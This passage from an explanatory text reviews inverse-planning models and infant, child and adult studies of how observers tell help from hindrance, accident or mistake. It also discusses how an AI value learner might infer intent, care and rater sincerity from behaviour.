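Now the observer sees one upward push. Because the three types were equally likely beforehand, the observer divides each entry in the top row by the row's total. The bystander is a helper with probability 0.58, indifferent with 0.31 and a hinderer with 0.12. A second push under the same conditions changes these probabilities to 0.75, 0.22 and 0.03. Indifference stays plausible longer than ill will because an indifferent agent pushes up fairly often by accident at this level of noise.

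If the bystander does nothing, the observer learns very little. Indifference rises from 0.33 to 0.37, and helper and hinderer stay tied.

The probabilities in the table depend only on the differences between the climber's prospects under each of the bystander's possible acts. If the climber were 0.3 better off whatever the bystander did, every probability would stay the same. In this sense the model measures help by how much an act changes things for the recipient, so a bystander gets no credit for benefits the recipient would have had anyway.

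An observer can also judge how much somebody cares from how much they give up to help. The more they give up, the more they seem to care. Suppose that the observer also considers a devoted helper, who cares three times as much as the ordinary one and so has a $\rho$ of 3. When the effort of pushing is 0.2, one upward push favors the devoted helper over the ordinary one by about 1.6 to 1. When the effort is 1, the ratio rises to about 2.7 to 1.

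The value of $\beta$ determines how much the observer can infer from a single act. If $\beta$ were 10 instead of 2, one push would raise the probability of a helper to 0.89, and if it were zero, the probability would stay at a third. But $\beta$ allows only for errors in choosing an action. As *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) points out, it does not cover people who have made a bad plan or are pursuing the wrong goal.

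So far the observer has known that the climber wants to go up. If the climber were equally likely to want the top or the bottom, an upward push would leave helper and hinderer tied at 0.35 each. If the observer were 80% sure that it wanted the top, they would stand at 0.48 and 0.21. The climber's bounce in the hill task could have swayed infants in this way. (The pusher, in this model, always knows what the climber wants, which real helpers often do not.)

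### Twenty adults and a maze

Ullman and colleagues tested the model on films of two characters in a maze that contained a flower and a tree. The small character wanted to reach either the flower or the tree, and about 40% of its moves failed. The large character's moves never failed, and it could push the small character and a boulder that appeared in half of the 24 scenarios. The large character might want to reach the flower or the tree itself, or to help or hinder the small character.

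In one scenario, the large character moves the boulder out of the small one's way, then pushes the small one onto the flower and leaves it there. In another, the large character passes over both objects, so its goal could be either one until it steps down and blocks the small character's path. The researchers showed each film in full and in three shorter versions that stopped earlier, for a total of 96 clips. After each clip, 20 adults chose one of the four goals for the large character and rated their confidence.

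The competing model, which resembled the cue-based account, used ten visible features, such as how far the large character had just moved and how close it was to the small one. The researchers fitted the weight of each feature to the adults' answers. The table shows the correlation between each model's probabilities and those answers, where 1 is perfect.

| Judgment | Inverse planning | Visible cues |
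|---|---|---|
| Wants the flower | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Wants the tree | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Wants to help | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Wants to hinder | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Help as opposed to hinder | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| All goals, full films only | 0.97 | 0.77 |

The cue model was slightly better than inverse planning at identifying which object a character wanted, and just as good at detecting that a character had some social goal. But it was poor at telling whether that goal was to help or to hinder. In many clips where adults were sure which they saw, the cue model rated the two about equally likely.

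The cue model also failed when the scenes changed. When the researchers fitted it to scenarios without a boulder, its correlation with adults on the boulder scenarios was only 0.42. When they fitted it to the boulder scenarios and tested it on the others, the correlation was 0.36. A rule learned from characters pushing each other is of little use when one character helps another by moving a boulder.

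This is good evidence against that particular rival, but the comparison was not quite even. The ten cues included the small character's distance from each object but not whether it had just moved closer to one, which is the most obvious visible sign of help. A model with that cue might have done better. The researchers also partly fitted the inverse planning model by averaging over reward settings they had chosen to suit the films. *The Representation of Third-Party Helping Interactions in Infancy* (Schlingloff-Nemecz, Tatone and Csibra, 2023) points out another limitation, that the adults picked from a list that already contained "help" and "hinder". The experiment therefore shows how people choose between these descriptions, but not whether they would have thought of them unprompted.

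*Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics* (Ying, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has since supported the general approach in a larger test. In it, 200 adults watched films of two characters moving themselves and various objects under simulated physics, and judged the characters' goals and whether the two were friendly, neutral or adversarial. The model generates hypotheses about each character's goal, attitude and strength, simulates what would follow, and favors hypotheses whose simulated paths stay close to those in the film. Its estimates correlated with the adults' judgments at 0.82 for goals and 0.78 for relationships. A neural network trained to label the scenes from visual features stayed below 0.6, as did a version of inverse planning without the physics, so planning alone was not enough to match the adults' judgments as closely.

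In the most instructive films, two characters want to take the same object to different places. Both hold the object and pull against each other, which looks a lot like carrying it together, and the network classified none of these relationships correctly. Inverse planning nearly always detected that the two were in conflict, but it identified their goals only 59% of the time, compared with 76% for people. It often inferred that one character was trying to thwart the other when that character only wanted the object.

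Schlingloff-Nemecz, Tatone and Csibra note that an agent may hinder another out of spite, where the other's loss is the aim, or as a side effect of both wanting the same thing. They add that infant researchers have not run tests to tell these apart. A value learner that confused them would attribute spite to an ordinary competitor, which would be a serious mistake in a system that judges people.

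### Where people saw help and the model did not

In one of the 2009 scenarios, the small character stands at the entrance to the room with the flower, trying to enter. The large character comes up from below, pushes it one step toward the flower, and then goes to the tree. Adults took the push as strong evidence of helping, but in the model it was not. The small character was already so close to its goal that it hardly needed a push, and a helper trying to save effort could just as well have stayed where it was.

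Perhaps adults give credit for any push in the right direction, which would mean they were relying on something closer to a cue. Or perhaps they weigh effort against benefit but think a friendly person will make a small effort even when it achieves almost nothing. One scenario is not enough to tell which explanation is right. By the end of the full films, the adults' top choice of goal matched the model's in 23 of 24 scenarios, so such disagreements mostly arose early on, when viewers had seen less.

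Ullman and colleagues also describe a kind of help that their model cannot represent. Its helpers act only if the recipient has some chance of a worthwhile reward, but people often help with things that will probably fail. A neighbor may spend an evening looking for a lost dog without much hope of finding it. The researchers suggest that a helper might value the recipient's prospects as well as the reward itself. Without that change, a machine using this model would give too little weight to hopeless efforts and small courtesies, even though both can be signs of goodwill.

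### Making a task easier or making it possible

Economists and psychologists define utility as reward minus cost. In their review, Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues define help as an act that aims to raise the utility of something the recipient is doing, either by lowering its cost or by raising its reward. The 2009 model already covers lower costs, because it subtracts the recipient's own costs from the recipient's reward. Shortening the recipient's walk to the flower therefore counts as help even if the recipient would have got there anyway.

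Much everyday help saves effort without changing the outcome. Someone who carries a neighbor's shopping upstairs usually saves the neighbor effort, but the shopping would have reached the kitchen anyway. To see this as help, an observer has to compare the effort the neighbor made with the effort the neighbor would have needed to do the task alone.

Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues suggest two simpler ideas that infants might have instead. One is that helping means enabling, so an act counts as help only if the recipient would otherwise have failed. The other is that helper and recipient are working together on a shared goal. An infant with the second idea would not care who ended up with the toy, and should be as happy to choose the recipient as the helper. Most infant experiments cannot distinguish these ideas from the full concept of helping, because they show a recipient who fails alone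 and succeeds with help.

Infants seem to have some of the abilities this inference requires. In *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017) showed 80 infants an agent that would jump a higher barrier, climb a steeper ramp or cross a wider gap to reach one target than to reach another. When both targets were later equally easy to reach, infants looked longer if the agent chose the one it had made less effort to reach (27.0 seconds against 21.6), as though they had expected it to choose the other. The infants seemed to be reasoning about rewards and effort, but only for a single agent acting for itself.

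Recognizing help also requires knowing which means lead to which ends. In *Infants and toddlers leverage their understanding of action goals to evaluate agents* (2023), a character failed to open a box with a toy inside. The toys in the boxes then changed places, and two helpers each opened a different box. Infants of 8 months and toddlers of 15 months differed in how they judged the helpers, in line with how well each age group understands means and ends.

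*Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility* (Schlingloff-Nemecz, Pomiechowska and colleagues, 2025) tested the full idea directly. Twelve-month-olds watched a circle take a long path around a wall to a strawberry when it was alone, and a short path when a square was there to open a door. In the test, the square opened a door on either a shorter path or a longer one, with the same effort each time. If infants had thought the square was trying to save the circle effort, the longer path should have surprised them. They looked for 20.8 seconds at the longer path and 17.8 seconds at the shorter one, but the Bayes factor favored no difference by about 2 to 1, which is weak evidence for no difference.

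In the next experiment, the square moved either an obstacle that was in the circle's way or one that was not. Infants looked for 15.9 seconds at the useless act and 16.4 at the useful one, and this time the Bayes factor favored no difference by about 9 to 1. The films were not too confusing, since infants did look longer when the circle itself took a pointless detour in the same setting (17.3 seconds, versus 10.0 when it did not), and the Bayes factor favored a difference by more than 300 to 1. Infants expected the circle to save its own effort but showed no sign of expecting the square to make the circle's task easier.

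Only 24 infants took part in each experiment, and infants may recognize help even if they can't predict a helper's next move. Children a few months older do better on other tests. Pepe, Woo and colleagues (2025), in *Helping and hindering guide infants' expectations about future behavior*, found that 14- and 15-month-olds who had seen one character push another up a hill expected that helper, rather than a hinderer, to move a wall out of the same recipient's way. The two acts look quite different, so simply remembering the movement would not explain this.

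The earliest evidence that it matters how hard the task is for the recipient comes from 16-month-olds. In *Toddlers Prefer Agents Who Help Those Facing Harder Tasks*, Woo, Liu and colleagues (2024) showed toddlers two characters trying to push boulders uphill, one on a steep slope and one on a shallow slope, each with its own helper. Fifteen of 20 toddlers reached for the helper on the steep slope. In an online version, toddlers looked longer at that helper, but they had no preference when the same helpers pushed boulders that nobody else was trying to move. This counts against the idea that toddlers just like whoever takes on the harder job. When the slopes were equal but one recipient was weaker, toddlers looked longer at the character that helped the weaker one (14.2 seconds against 10.5).

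These results fit the full idea of help, but they also fit the idea that help means enabling, or making success possible. The recipient on the shallow slope had already climbed a steeper one by itself, so it could manage alone. The other recipient faced a slope steeper than any it had climbed. A toddler who thinks help means enabling would therefore also choose the helper on the steep slope. Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues raise this objection to experiments that compare hard tasks with easy ones.

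Their own study of 64 three-year-olds avoids this problem. The recipient could always reach its apple, though sometimes only by the long path. One character cleared the short path, while another either moved a rock that made no difference or blocked the short path. The experimenter then asked which one had helped. Children chose the character that had cleared the short path 61% of the time when the other act was irrelevant and 64% of the time when it was a hindrance. Both figures are above chance, but not by much. The 89% interval for the 61% figure starts at 51%, and 33 of the 64 children initially answered "both". The comparison with a hinderer always came last, so practice may have improved the children's answers to it.

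The same children were less discerning when they did the helping. They could move a rock on the short path or one on the long path, and they chose the more useful rock 59% of the time when there was one apple and 45% of the time when there were two. Neither figure differed reliably from chance. Moving either rock would have let the character get an apple, so a child who counts any improvement as help had no reason to choose carefully. The evidence that children see help as saving somebody effort currently begins at about age three and comes mainly from this one study.

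### What a machine would need

An engineer can copy the computation whether or not infants perform it, since the model already runs on a computer. A designer would probably rather match adults than one-year-olds anyway. But the computation needs a list of people's possible goals, a model of how much effort their actions take, and a scene small enough to plan in. The researchers supplied all three in the 2009 experiment.

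An observer who overlooks a possible goal can become confident in the wrong one. The bystander on the hill, for example, might also want the climber out of its own way and gain a reward of 1 by pushing it up. If all four possibilities start out equally likely, the probability of this selfish motive is 0.45 after one upward push, and the probability of helping is only 0.32. A second push lowers the probability of helping to 0.30. An observer who had never considered the selfish motive would be 75% sure after two pushes that the bystander was helping, and more pushes would make that observer more certain even if the bystander was selfish.

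Social goals also include more than helping and hindering. In *Incorporating Rich Social Interactions Into MDPs*, Tejwani, Kuo and colleagues (2021) concluded that robots planning with a single care weight of this sort could not represent competition, coercion or exchange, because how one agent competes or trades depends on what the other intends. They therefore made each robot's reward also depend on its estimate of the other's attitude. An observer that relies on a single care weight might mistake a trade for mutual kindness.

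Adding goals to the list increases the computing time. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) show that the time for exact inference grows with the product of the number of goals, the planning effort per step and the number of steps. The films of Ying and colleagues allow 36 goals per character, which makes 1,296 pairs of goals for two characters, before counting how they might feel about each other or how strong they might be. Even with shortcuts, the model needs many simulations per film.

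Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose guessing a goal first and then checking it. They asked 100 people to work out which word somebody was spelling with lettered blocks. Someone who sees an "i" go on top of "nk" may think of "pink", but should drop the idea if the next move puts a "t" on top of the "p" needed next. Their program generates a few words that fit the letters so far, then uses inverse planning to discard any for which the latest move would make no sense. Its guesses were closer to people's than those of exact inference over hundreds of words, and it used a fraction of the computation. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) goes further by representing a robot's hypotheses about a demonstrator's intent as short computer programs instead of entries on a list.

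Every step in a maze takes the same effort, but effort is harder to judge elsewhere. Suppose a value learner notices that someone has corrected a stranger's long article. Two hours of correcting by hand suggests that the person cares a good deal, while running a program with one click suggests much less. A learner that misjudges the effort will also misjudge the goodwill, even if it understands perfectly what the stranger wanted.

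The number of possible arrangements is a problem even in toy worlds. In a maze with 40 free squares, two characters can stand in 1,560 arrangements. Adding a boulder raises the number to 59,280, and then adding a third character raises it to about 2.2 million. An office or an online forum has no complete list of arrangements, so a planner would need a much smaller summary of what matters in the situation.

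Language models may be able to supply that summary. In *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026) gave people short stories, such as one in which two people share a burrito. In their system, one language-model component lists what the pair could have done instead, another scores each option for effort, awkwardness and how well it satisfies them, and a small Bayesian model makes the inferences. Across six experiments with 1,554 participants, the system captured people's inferences about the pair's desires, surroundings and closeness.

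The stories were about closeness, not help, but the same split between the language model and Bayes' rule could work for help too. The language model would have to generate both innocent and selfish explanations, since Bayes' rule cannot recover any that are left out. An engineer could check for missing explanations by adding plausible motives by hand and measuring how often the system's judgment about who was helping changes.

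## Telling intended help from lucky or mistaken help

The model of helping in the last section assumes that the helper knows what the recipient wants, but real helpers are often unsure or wrong. Suppose a neighbor pours water on your plants while you are away. Much the same movement could be help, a lucky accident, a mistake or deliberate harm. If the plants are thirsty ferns and the neighbor meant to water them, it is help. If the neighbor was only emptying a bucket over the fence, it is a lucky accident. If the plant is a cactus and the water rots it, the neighbor has made a mistake, or has harmed you on purpose if they knew the water would do that.

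Inverse planning can deal with such cases if the observer infers beliefs as well as goals:

$$P(G, B \mid A) \propto P(A \mid G, B)\, P(G, B)$$

Here $A$ is the action, $G$ is the agent's goal and $B$ is what the agent believes. The observer now looks for pairs of goal and belief that would make the action sensible, but very different pairs can explain it equally well. The neighbor who watered the cactus may have meant well and not known that the water would harm it, or may have known and meant harm. To choose between these explanations, the observer needs some idea of which pair was more likely beforehand, or separate evidence about what the neighbor knew.

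### A lion, two elephants and two doors

Hamlin, Ullman and colleagues (2013), in *The mentalistic basis of core social cognition*, tested whether ten-month-olds take a helper's knowledge into account. The helpers moved the same way in every version of the puppet show, and the versions differed only in what the puppets could have wanted or known. This makes the show a better test of the mentalistic account than the hill task, where helping and hindering look different.

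First, a lion looked through two openings in a wall and grabbed a toy, either a flower or a duck. It did this four times and always took the same toy, even though the toys kept swapping places. Then doors blocked both openings, and the lion jumped up and down behind the wall without getting over it. Finally, two elephants took turns lifting a door. One always let the lion reach the toy it had taken before, and the other always let it reach the toy it hadn't taken. Each time, the lion went through and took the toy that was there.

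The researchers showed each of three versions to 30 infants. In the first, both toys were there from the start and the elephants watched the lion choose, so they could have known which toy it preferred. In the second, the lion chose the same way, but the elephants were offstage. In the third, the elephants watched, but only one toy was there at first, and taking the only toy available is weak evidence of a preference.

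How much an observer can infer from an elephant's choice depends on what the elephant knows. Suppose the lion wants the flower 90% of the time, and an elephant is equally likely to be a helper, a hinderer or neutral. If the elephant watched the lion, it opens the flower door 90% of the time as a helper, 50% as a neutral agent and 10% as a hinderer. Seeing it open that door once raises the probability that it is a helper from 0.33 to 0.60. If the elephant did not watch, it can only guess, so all three types open the flower door half the time and the probability stays at 0.33.

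The researchers compared four classes of model. The table shows the share of infants that each class predicted would reach for the elephant that gave the lion access to the toy it had taken before.

| Account of the infants | Lion chose, elephants watched | Lion chose, elephants away | Only one toy, elephants watched |
|---|---|---|---|
| They consider the lion's preference and the elephants' knowledge | 75% | 50% | 50% |
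| They consider the lion's preference but not the elephants' knowledge | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| They treat any toy the lion takes as its goal | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| They do not distinguish the elephants | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| What infants chose | 24 of 30 (80%) | 14 of 30 (47%) | 14 of 30 (47%) |

A cue-based account would predict the same result in all three versions. If infants like any elephant that lets the lion repeat its earlier action, they should have preferred that elephant every time. If they respond to the lifting itself, which was the same for both elephants, they should have had no preference in any version.

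The data favored the full mentalistic model over the model without knowledge by 187 to 1 when both predicted the exact percentages in the table. When they predicted only "more than half" or "exactly half", the ratio fell to 5.8 to 1. The lower ratio is fairer because nobody had a strong reason to expect exactly 75%. It is moderate evidence, and it comes entirely from the 30 infants who saw the version with the elephants away.

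Those infants had also spent less time looking at the elephants, so they may have had more trouble remembering which was which. In the version with one toy, the second toy was new when it appeared, which could have attracted some infants. Neither problem explains both null results, but each control changed something besides the puppets' minds. Hamlin and colleagues did rule out one simpler explanation, that the puppeteer was giving cues. A person who watched recordings of the shows could not tell from the puppeteer's behavior which elephant was helpful.

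A brief search found no exact replication by another laboratory. The closest study is a Harvard laboratory's study of boxes and swapped toys, described in the last section. In one of its experiments, 16 eight-month-olds first saw a bear take a toy directly from an open box. They later looked for 12.3 seconds at the puppet that opened the toy's new box and 8.7 seconds at the one that opened its old box. When the bear instead had to open a box to get its toy, 21 of 24 toddlers chose the puppet that opened the toy's new box, but 20 of 24 eight-month-olds chose the one that opened the old box. These results are good evidence that infants' judgments depend on what they think the recipient wants. The study does not test whether infants consider what the helper knows, because both helpers had watched the toys change places.

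### Failed attempts, accidents and false beliefs

*Preschoolers Focus on Others' Intentions When Forming Sociomoral Judgments* describes a 2013 experiment in which Hamlin also tested intent against outcome directly. A puppet struggled to open a box. Some helpers opened it and others tried but failed, while some hinderers kept it shut and others tried but failed. Eight-month-olds preferred a failed helper to a failed hinderer, even though the box stayed shut when the helper failed and opened when the hinderer failed. They had no preference between a successful helper and a failed one. Five-month-olds preferred helpers to hinderers when both succeeded, but not when both failed.

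A laboratory in Seoul later tested the same idea with a different measure, looking time. In *The Development of Infants' Sensitivity to Behavioral Intentions*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2015) showed infants films of hill scenes. They then timed how long the infants looked when the climber, a circle, approached the helper or the hinderer, as in the second test of the 2007 study. Longer looking at the approach to the hinderer suggests surprise.

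| Age and film | Circle approached the hinderer | Circle approached the helper |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months, help succeeded | 26.7 seconds | 11.0 seconds |
| 12 months, help failed | 11.8 seconds | 15.5 seconds |
| 16 months, help failed | 30.9 seconds | 13.7 seconds |
| 12 months, film stopped halfway up the hill | 26.5 seconds | 12.2 seconds |

Each figure is the average for only eight infants. Ten adults who watched the failed attempt all described it as help, so the film was clear enough. Lee and colleagues think that 12-month-olds can use intentions but have trouble when the outcome conflicts with them, which would explain why the infants succeeded when the film stopped before the outcome.

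The last row is weaker evidence than it looks, because when the film stopped, the helper had just moved the circle closer to the top and the hinderer had just moved it further away. Infants who cared only about the circle's progress would have responded in the same way. The paper's abstract concludes that infants this age expect the circle to approach a well-meaning agent "regardless of the outcome", but the second row of the table contradicts this. The Seoul study therefore supports Hamlin's finding at 16 months but not at 8 months. Its looking test is also more demanding for infants than a simple choice.

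Accidents also separate intent from outcome, since the agent was not trying to help or harm anyone. According to *Social Evaluation of Intentional, Truly Accidental, and Negligently Accidental Helpers and Harmers* (2017), ten-month-olds judge accidental helpers and harmers by their intentions, except when the accident results from negligence. Adults also blame people for not taking enough care.

Intended help is even harder to identify when the helper has a false belief. Suppose someone swapped the bear's toys between the boxes while the helpers were out of the room. A helper who opened the old box would be trying to help but would fail, while a puppet that opened the new box would give the bear its toy without meaning to. *Toddlers' social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs* (Woo, 2022) reports three experiments in which 15-month-olds judged such agents by their intentions.

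A brief search found no independent replications of the work on accidents or false beliefs. All these studies build on the basic preference for helpers, which is in doubt, so results from small experiments on helpers who fail call for particular caution.

### Children who judge by the damage

Children old enough to explain their judgments give answers that seem to conflict with the infant findings. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget told children about a well-meaning child who accidentally broke 15 cups and a badly behaved child who accidentally broke one. Children of about 6 or 7 said that the one who broke 15 cups was naughtier. Older children blamed the one with bad intentions.

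Piaget's task was hard for young children because they had to remember two stories and compare them. *Explaining the U-Shaped Development of Intent-Based Moral Judgments* (Margoni and Surian, 2016) reviews the studies that followed. With simpler tasks, even three-year-olds pay some attention to intentions. Children still shift from relying more on outcomes to relying more on intentions, but they do so at age 4 or 5, earlier than Piaget found. With age, they condemn failed attempts to harm more strongly and accidental harm less strongly. Several research groups have found this shift over decades, so it is much better established than any of the infant results on intent.

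The cause is more controversial. On one view, preschoolers acquire a new concept of wrongdoing, in which intentions matter. On the other, they already have the concept but cannot yet apply it when an adult asks them a question, because they have to hold back the obvious answer, that the child who broke more cups is worse. Holding it back takes executive function, the mental skills people use to control attention and suppress impulses.

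Margoni and Surian favor the second view. They argue mainly that infants already judge by intentions, and that it would be odd for children to gain this ability, lose it and then regain it. They compare the puzzle with research on false beliefs, where infants seem to pass tests that measure looking, but three-year-olds fail when an experimenter asks them questions. If they are right, preschoolers should also judge by intentions when nobody asks for a verbal answer.

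The argument assumes a "rich interpretation" of the infant studies, as Margoni and Surian acknowledge, and they wrote before ManyBabies 4 found no preference for the helper. If infants were responding to cues, or to nothing consistent, there would be no early ability whose later loss needs explaining. Differences in executive function could still explain why preschoolers focus on outcomes, but this would need support from tests on preschoolers themselves.

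### What adults blame and what they call intentional

Adults also take outcomes into account. The psychologist Fiery Cushman, cited by Margoni and Surian, reported in 2008 that people judge how good or bad someone is mostly by intentions, but decide how much punishment the person deserves by both intentions and outcomes. For example, if two equally careless drivers run a red light and one hits a pedestrian, many people would call them equally reckless but punish the one who hit the pedestrian more. Cushman later explained this with two separate processes, one for assessing what the agent was thinking and another for tracing who caused the harm. Researchers have found that outcomes also affect children's judgments of punishment, but a brief search found no direct replication of the 2008 study.

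The wording of an engineer's questions to raters therefore matters. Raters who are asked "Should we penalize this user?" will base their answers partly on how much damage the user did. A system that treats those answers as measurements of intent would underestimate the malice of people whose attacks fail and overestimate the malice of people whose mistakes do serious damage.

Asking people directly about intent does not fully solve the problem, because their answers can depend on whether the outcome was good or bad. In 2003, the philosopher Joshua Knobe told people about a company chairman whose adviser warns him that a program will make money but also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he cares only about profit, not the environment, and approves the program. About 82% of people said that he harmed the environment intentionally. In a second version, the program will help the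 environment and the chairman gives the same reply, but only about 23% said that he helped it intentionally. Many Labs 2, a project in which dozens of laboratories repeated well-known psychology experiments, found a large effect again in 2018.

The chairman puts no weight on the environment in either story, so his care weight $\rho$ is zero in both, and the harm or benefit is a side effect. Adults seem to be answering a slightly different question, perhaps whether he deserves blame or credit. A system trained to detect intent from their answers would learn to find it wherever harm was foreseeable. That might be useful for deciding whom to blame, but the system would mistake indifferent people for hostile ones.

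### Why behavior alone cannot separate bad aims from bad planning

A value learner faces a more general form of this difficulty. When someone's action turns out badly, they may have wanted that result, or they may have wanted a good one and chosen the wrong way to get it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that no amount of observed behavior is enough to determine which is true without further assumptions.

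They give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely pair of cards could beat her hand, but Bob has been betting with great confidence. Alice calls his bet. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be in love with Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. In this situation the two aims are opposites, but they lead to the same action.

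To state the general result, Armstrong and Mindermann split a person into two parts. The reward function $R$ represents what the person wants. The planner $p$ represents how they turn wants into actions, including all their biases and mistakes. Together these produce the policy $\pi$, which specifies what the person does in every situation:

$$p(R) = \pi$$

The learner sees only $\pi$ and has to recover both $p$ and $R$. For any reward function at all, some planner would turn it into the observed behavior. Consider a rater who always prefers the wrong answer to the right one. Three simple explanations fit perfectly:

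- The rater wants wrong answers to win and always chooses what they want.
- The rater wants right answers to win and always chooses the opposite of what they want.
- The rater wants nothing and follows a fixed habit.

Watching the rater for longer cannot show which of the three explanations is right, because they all predict the same future choices. Whatever a system decides to do from $\pi$ alone, its shortfall would be at least half the worst possible one under some reward function that fits the behavior.

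Scientists often choose the simplest of several explanations that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this does not help here if simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Once a program contains the policy, it needs only a few more lines to add "and the person wants exactly what they do". A realistic account needs many more lines to describe how people go wrong. In one experiment, for instance, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Simplicity also cannot distinguish an explanation from its mirror image, in which the wants and the planner are both reversed, because reversing them takes so little extra code.

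The claim that a realistic account is more complex than these trivial ones is a conjecture, which they support with informal arguments. The mirror-image problem is easier to demonstrate, and it applies directly to the inverse planning model:

$$\exp\big(\beta\, Q\big) = \exp\big((-\beta)(-Q)\big)$$

A competent helper, with a positive $\beta$, behaves exactly like an agent with the opposite wants who reliably chooses the worst option for itself. The model avoids this ambiguity only because its designers required $\beta$ to be positive, which assumes that people tend to act in ways that get them what they want.

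Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of starting point a normative assumption. They point out that people often agree about each other's aims and mistakes, so people must share some assumptions beyond simplicity. A machine may therefore still be able to infer intentions, but the result shows that somebody has to supply the assumptions and that more data on behavior will not reveal whether they were the right ones.

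### Recovering goals from failed plans

One useful assumption is that people try to plan well but stop thinking too soon. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presents a program that infers goals on this basis. In one test, an agent wants the blue gem in a maze with three colored gems and locked doors, where each key works only once. It uses its first key on a door that brings it closer to the gem, without realizing that it needed to collect two other keys, so it gets stuck and never reaches the gem. The program correctly infers that the agent wanted the blue gem, whereas an observer who judged by the outcome would conclude that it did not.

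The program assumes that the agent searches for a plan until it has used up a limited and partly random amount of effort. The agent then carries out the most promising partial plan it has found, and searches again when the plan runs out or something unexpected happens. The program keeps many hypotheses, each with a goal and a partial plan. As the agent moves, the program gives more weight to hypotheses that predicted the move and extends their plans only when needed.

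This works better than adding random noise to each action, as ordinary inverse reinforcement learning does. In another maze, the agent sets off with one key and then turns back for a second. The noisy model still gives the yellow gem a high probability after the agent turns back, because it treats the reversal as a random slip. The planning model treats it as a change of plan, which is evidence for the blue gem. When eight people judged ten such routes, their answers correlated at 0.89 with the planning model's and 0.51 with the noisy model's.

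Zhi-Xuan and colleagues then tested the program on routes from five real people, whose way of planning was unknown. Three quarters of the way through, its top guess was right 79% of the time with three possible gems, and 73% of the time in a task with five possible words. However, when simulated agents in the word task used a much cruder way of judging their progress, accuracy fell from 87% to 43%. Some of that drop was unavoidable because those agents behaved erratically, but a wrong assumption about how people plan can also reduce accuracy.

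The 2021 paper on modeling mistakes, mentioned in the last section, allows for more kinds of mistake by adding agents who confuse their goal with a similar one and agents whose hands slip. These models explain failures that would otherwise look deliberate or random.

They do not refute Armstrong and Mindermann, because they rely on the kind of assumption that the proof shows is necessary. The program excludes agents that search for the worst plan and any goal not on its list. In one test, the list contains 20 possible goals for someone breaking into computer servers, including vandalism and data theft, and the program identifies the right one 87% of the time by the later stages. But every goal on the list is an attack, so the program can't distinguish an attacker from an administrator doing repairs.

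### A rater who marks a wrong answer as good

Suppose a rater marks an answer as good, but the preference learner's developers know it is wrong. The label is wrong whether the rater was mistaken or hostile, but the explanation affects what to expect from the rater's later labels. A rater who is confused about chemistry may be reliable on history, while a hostile one may mislead the system on any subject.

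How much the label reveals about a rater's intentions depends on how many people know the right answer. In this example, 80% of raters are sincere and approve answers they believe are right, 10% are careless and choose at random, and 10% are hostile and approve answers they believe are wrong. All three types are equally likely to know the right answer. The table gives the probability that a rater belongs to each type after approving one wrong answer.

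| Share of people who know the right answer | Sincere | Careless | Hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 20% | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

Approving a wrong answer to an easy question is strong evidence that a rater is hostile. If half of people get the question wrong, it is no evidence at all, just as opening a door was no evidence about the intentions of an elephant that had not seen the lion choose. If most people get the question wrong, approving the wrong answer is slight evidence of sincerity, because a hostile rater would share the misconception and reject the answer, thinking it correct.

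Under a model of limited planning, the position of an error is a second clue to the rater's intent. Suppose the answer is a ten-step calculation, and a sincere rater always checks the first step but has a 20% chance of stopping after each step. This rater would miss an error in step 2 only 20% of the time, but an error in step 10 about 87% of the time. A hostile rater who notices everything and approves every wrong answer would approve both. A hostile rater is therefore 5 times as likely as a sincere one to approve an error in step 2, but only about 1.15 times as likely to approve one in step 10. A brief search found no test of this method on real raters.

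Both clues work only if hostile raters disguise themselves carelessly. A hostile rater who approves only subtle errors, and only as often as a tired but honest rater would, produces the same labels as the honest one. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument then applies in full, and no analysis of those labels can tell the two raters apart. The developers would need other evidence, such as whether the rater had opened a document that showed the answer was wrong. This corresponds to checking whether the elephants were on stage.

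Such evidence is easiest to use when the developers know the right answer. They can mix questions of varying difficulty that they know the answers to into the rater's work and see which ones the rater gets wrong. But a value learner most needs human judgment on questions nobody has an answer key for, including most questions about what people should want. Nobody can check those labels against a known answer, so the learner has to rely on what it has learned about the rater elsewhere.

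## From a helpful act to a good character

After a value learner correctly infers that a source meant to help somebody, it still has to predict how the source will treat other people in order to decide how far to trust the source. The source may have a kind disposition, a stable tendency to treat people in general well, or it may be fond of that one recipient and care little about anyone else. An observer who takes the help as a sign of fondness for the recipient, rather than of general kindness, makes a relationship inference.

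The care weight $\rho$ from the inverse planning model can express both possibilities if each pair of people has its own weight:

$$\rho_{jk} = g_j + t_{jk}$$

Here $g_j$ is how much source $j$ cares about people in general, and $t_{jk}$ is how much more or less $j$ cares about person $k$ in particular. If the learner only sees the source help Ann, it can estimate the sum of the two numbers precisely but cannot tell how much of that sum is general kindness.

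### Counting recipients instead of acts

Suppose a source with a kind disposition helps anyone in need with probability 0.9, while a source who is only close to Ann helps her with probability 0.9 and other people with probability 0.5. The learner initially gives the two kinds of source equal probability, then watches the source help Ann five times. Either kind would do that with probability $0.9^5$, or about 0.59, so the two remain equally probable, as they would after fifty acts of help to Ann.

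If the source then helps Ben once, the probability of a kind disposition rises to $0.9/(0.9+0.5)$, or 0.64. If the source refuses, the probability falls to $0.1/(0.1+0.5)$, or 0.17. The refusal is more informative because a kind source rarely refuses, whereas a source who is close only to Ann would still help Ben half the time.

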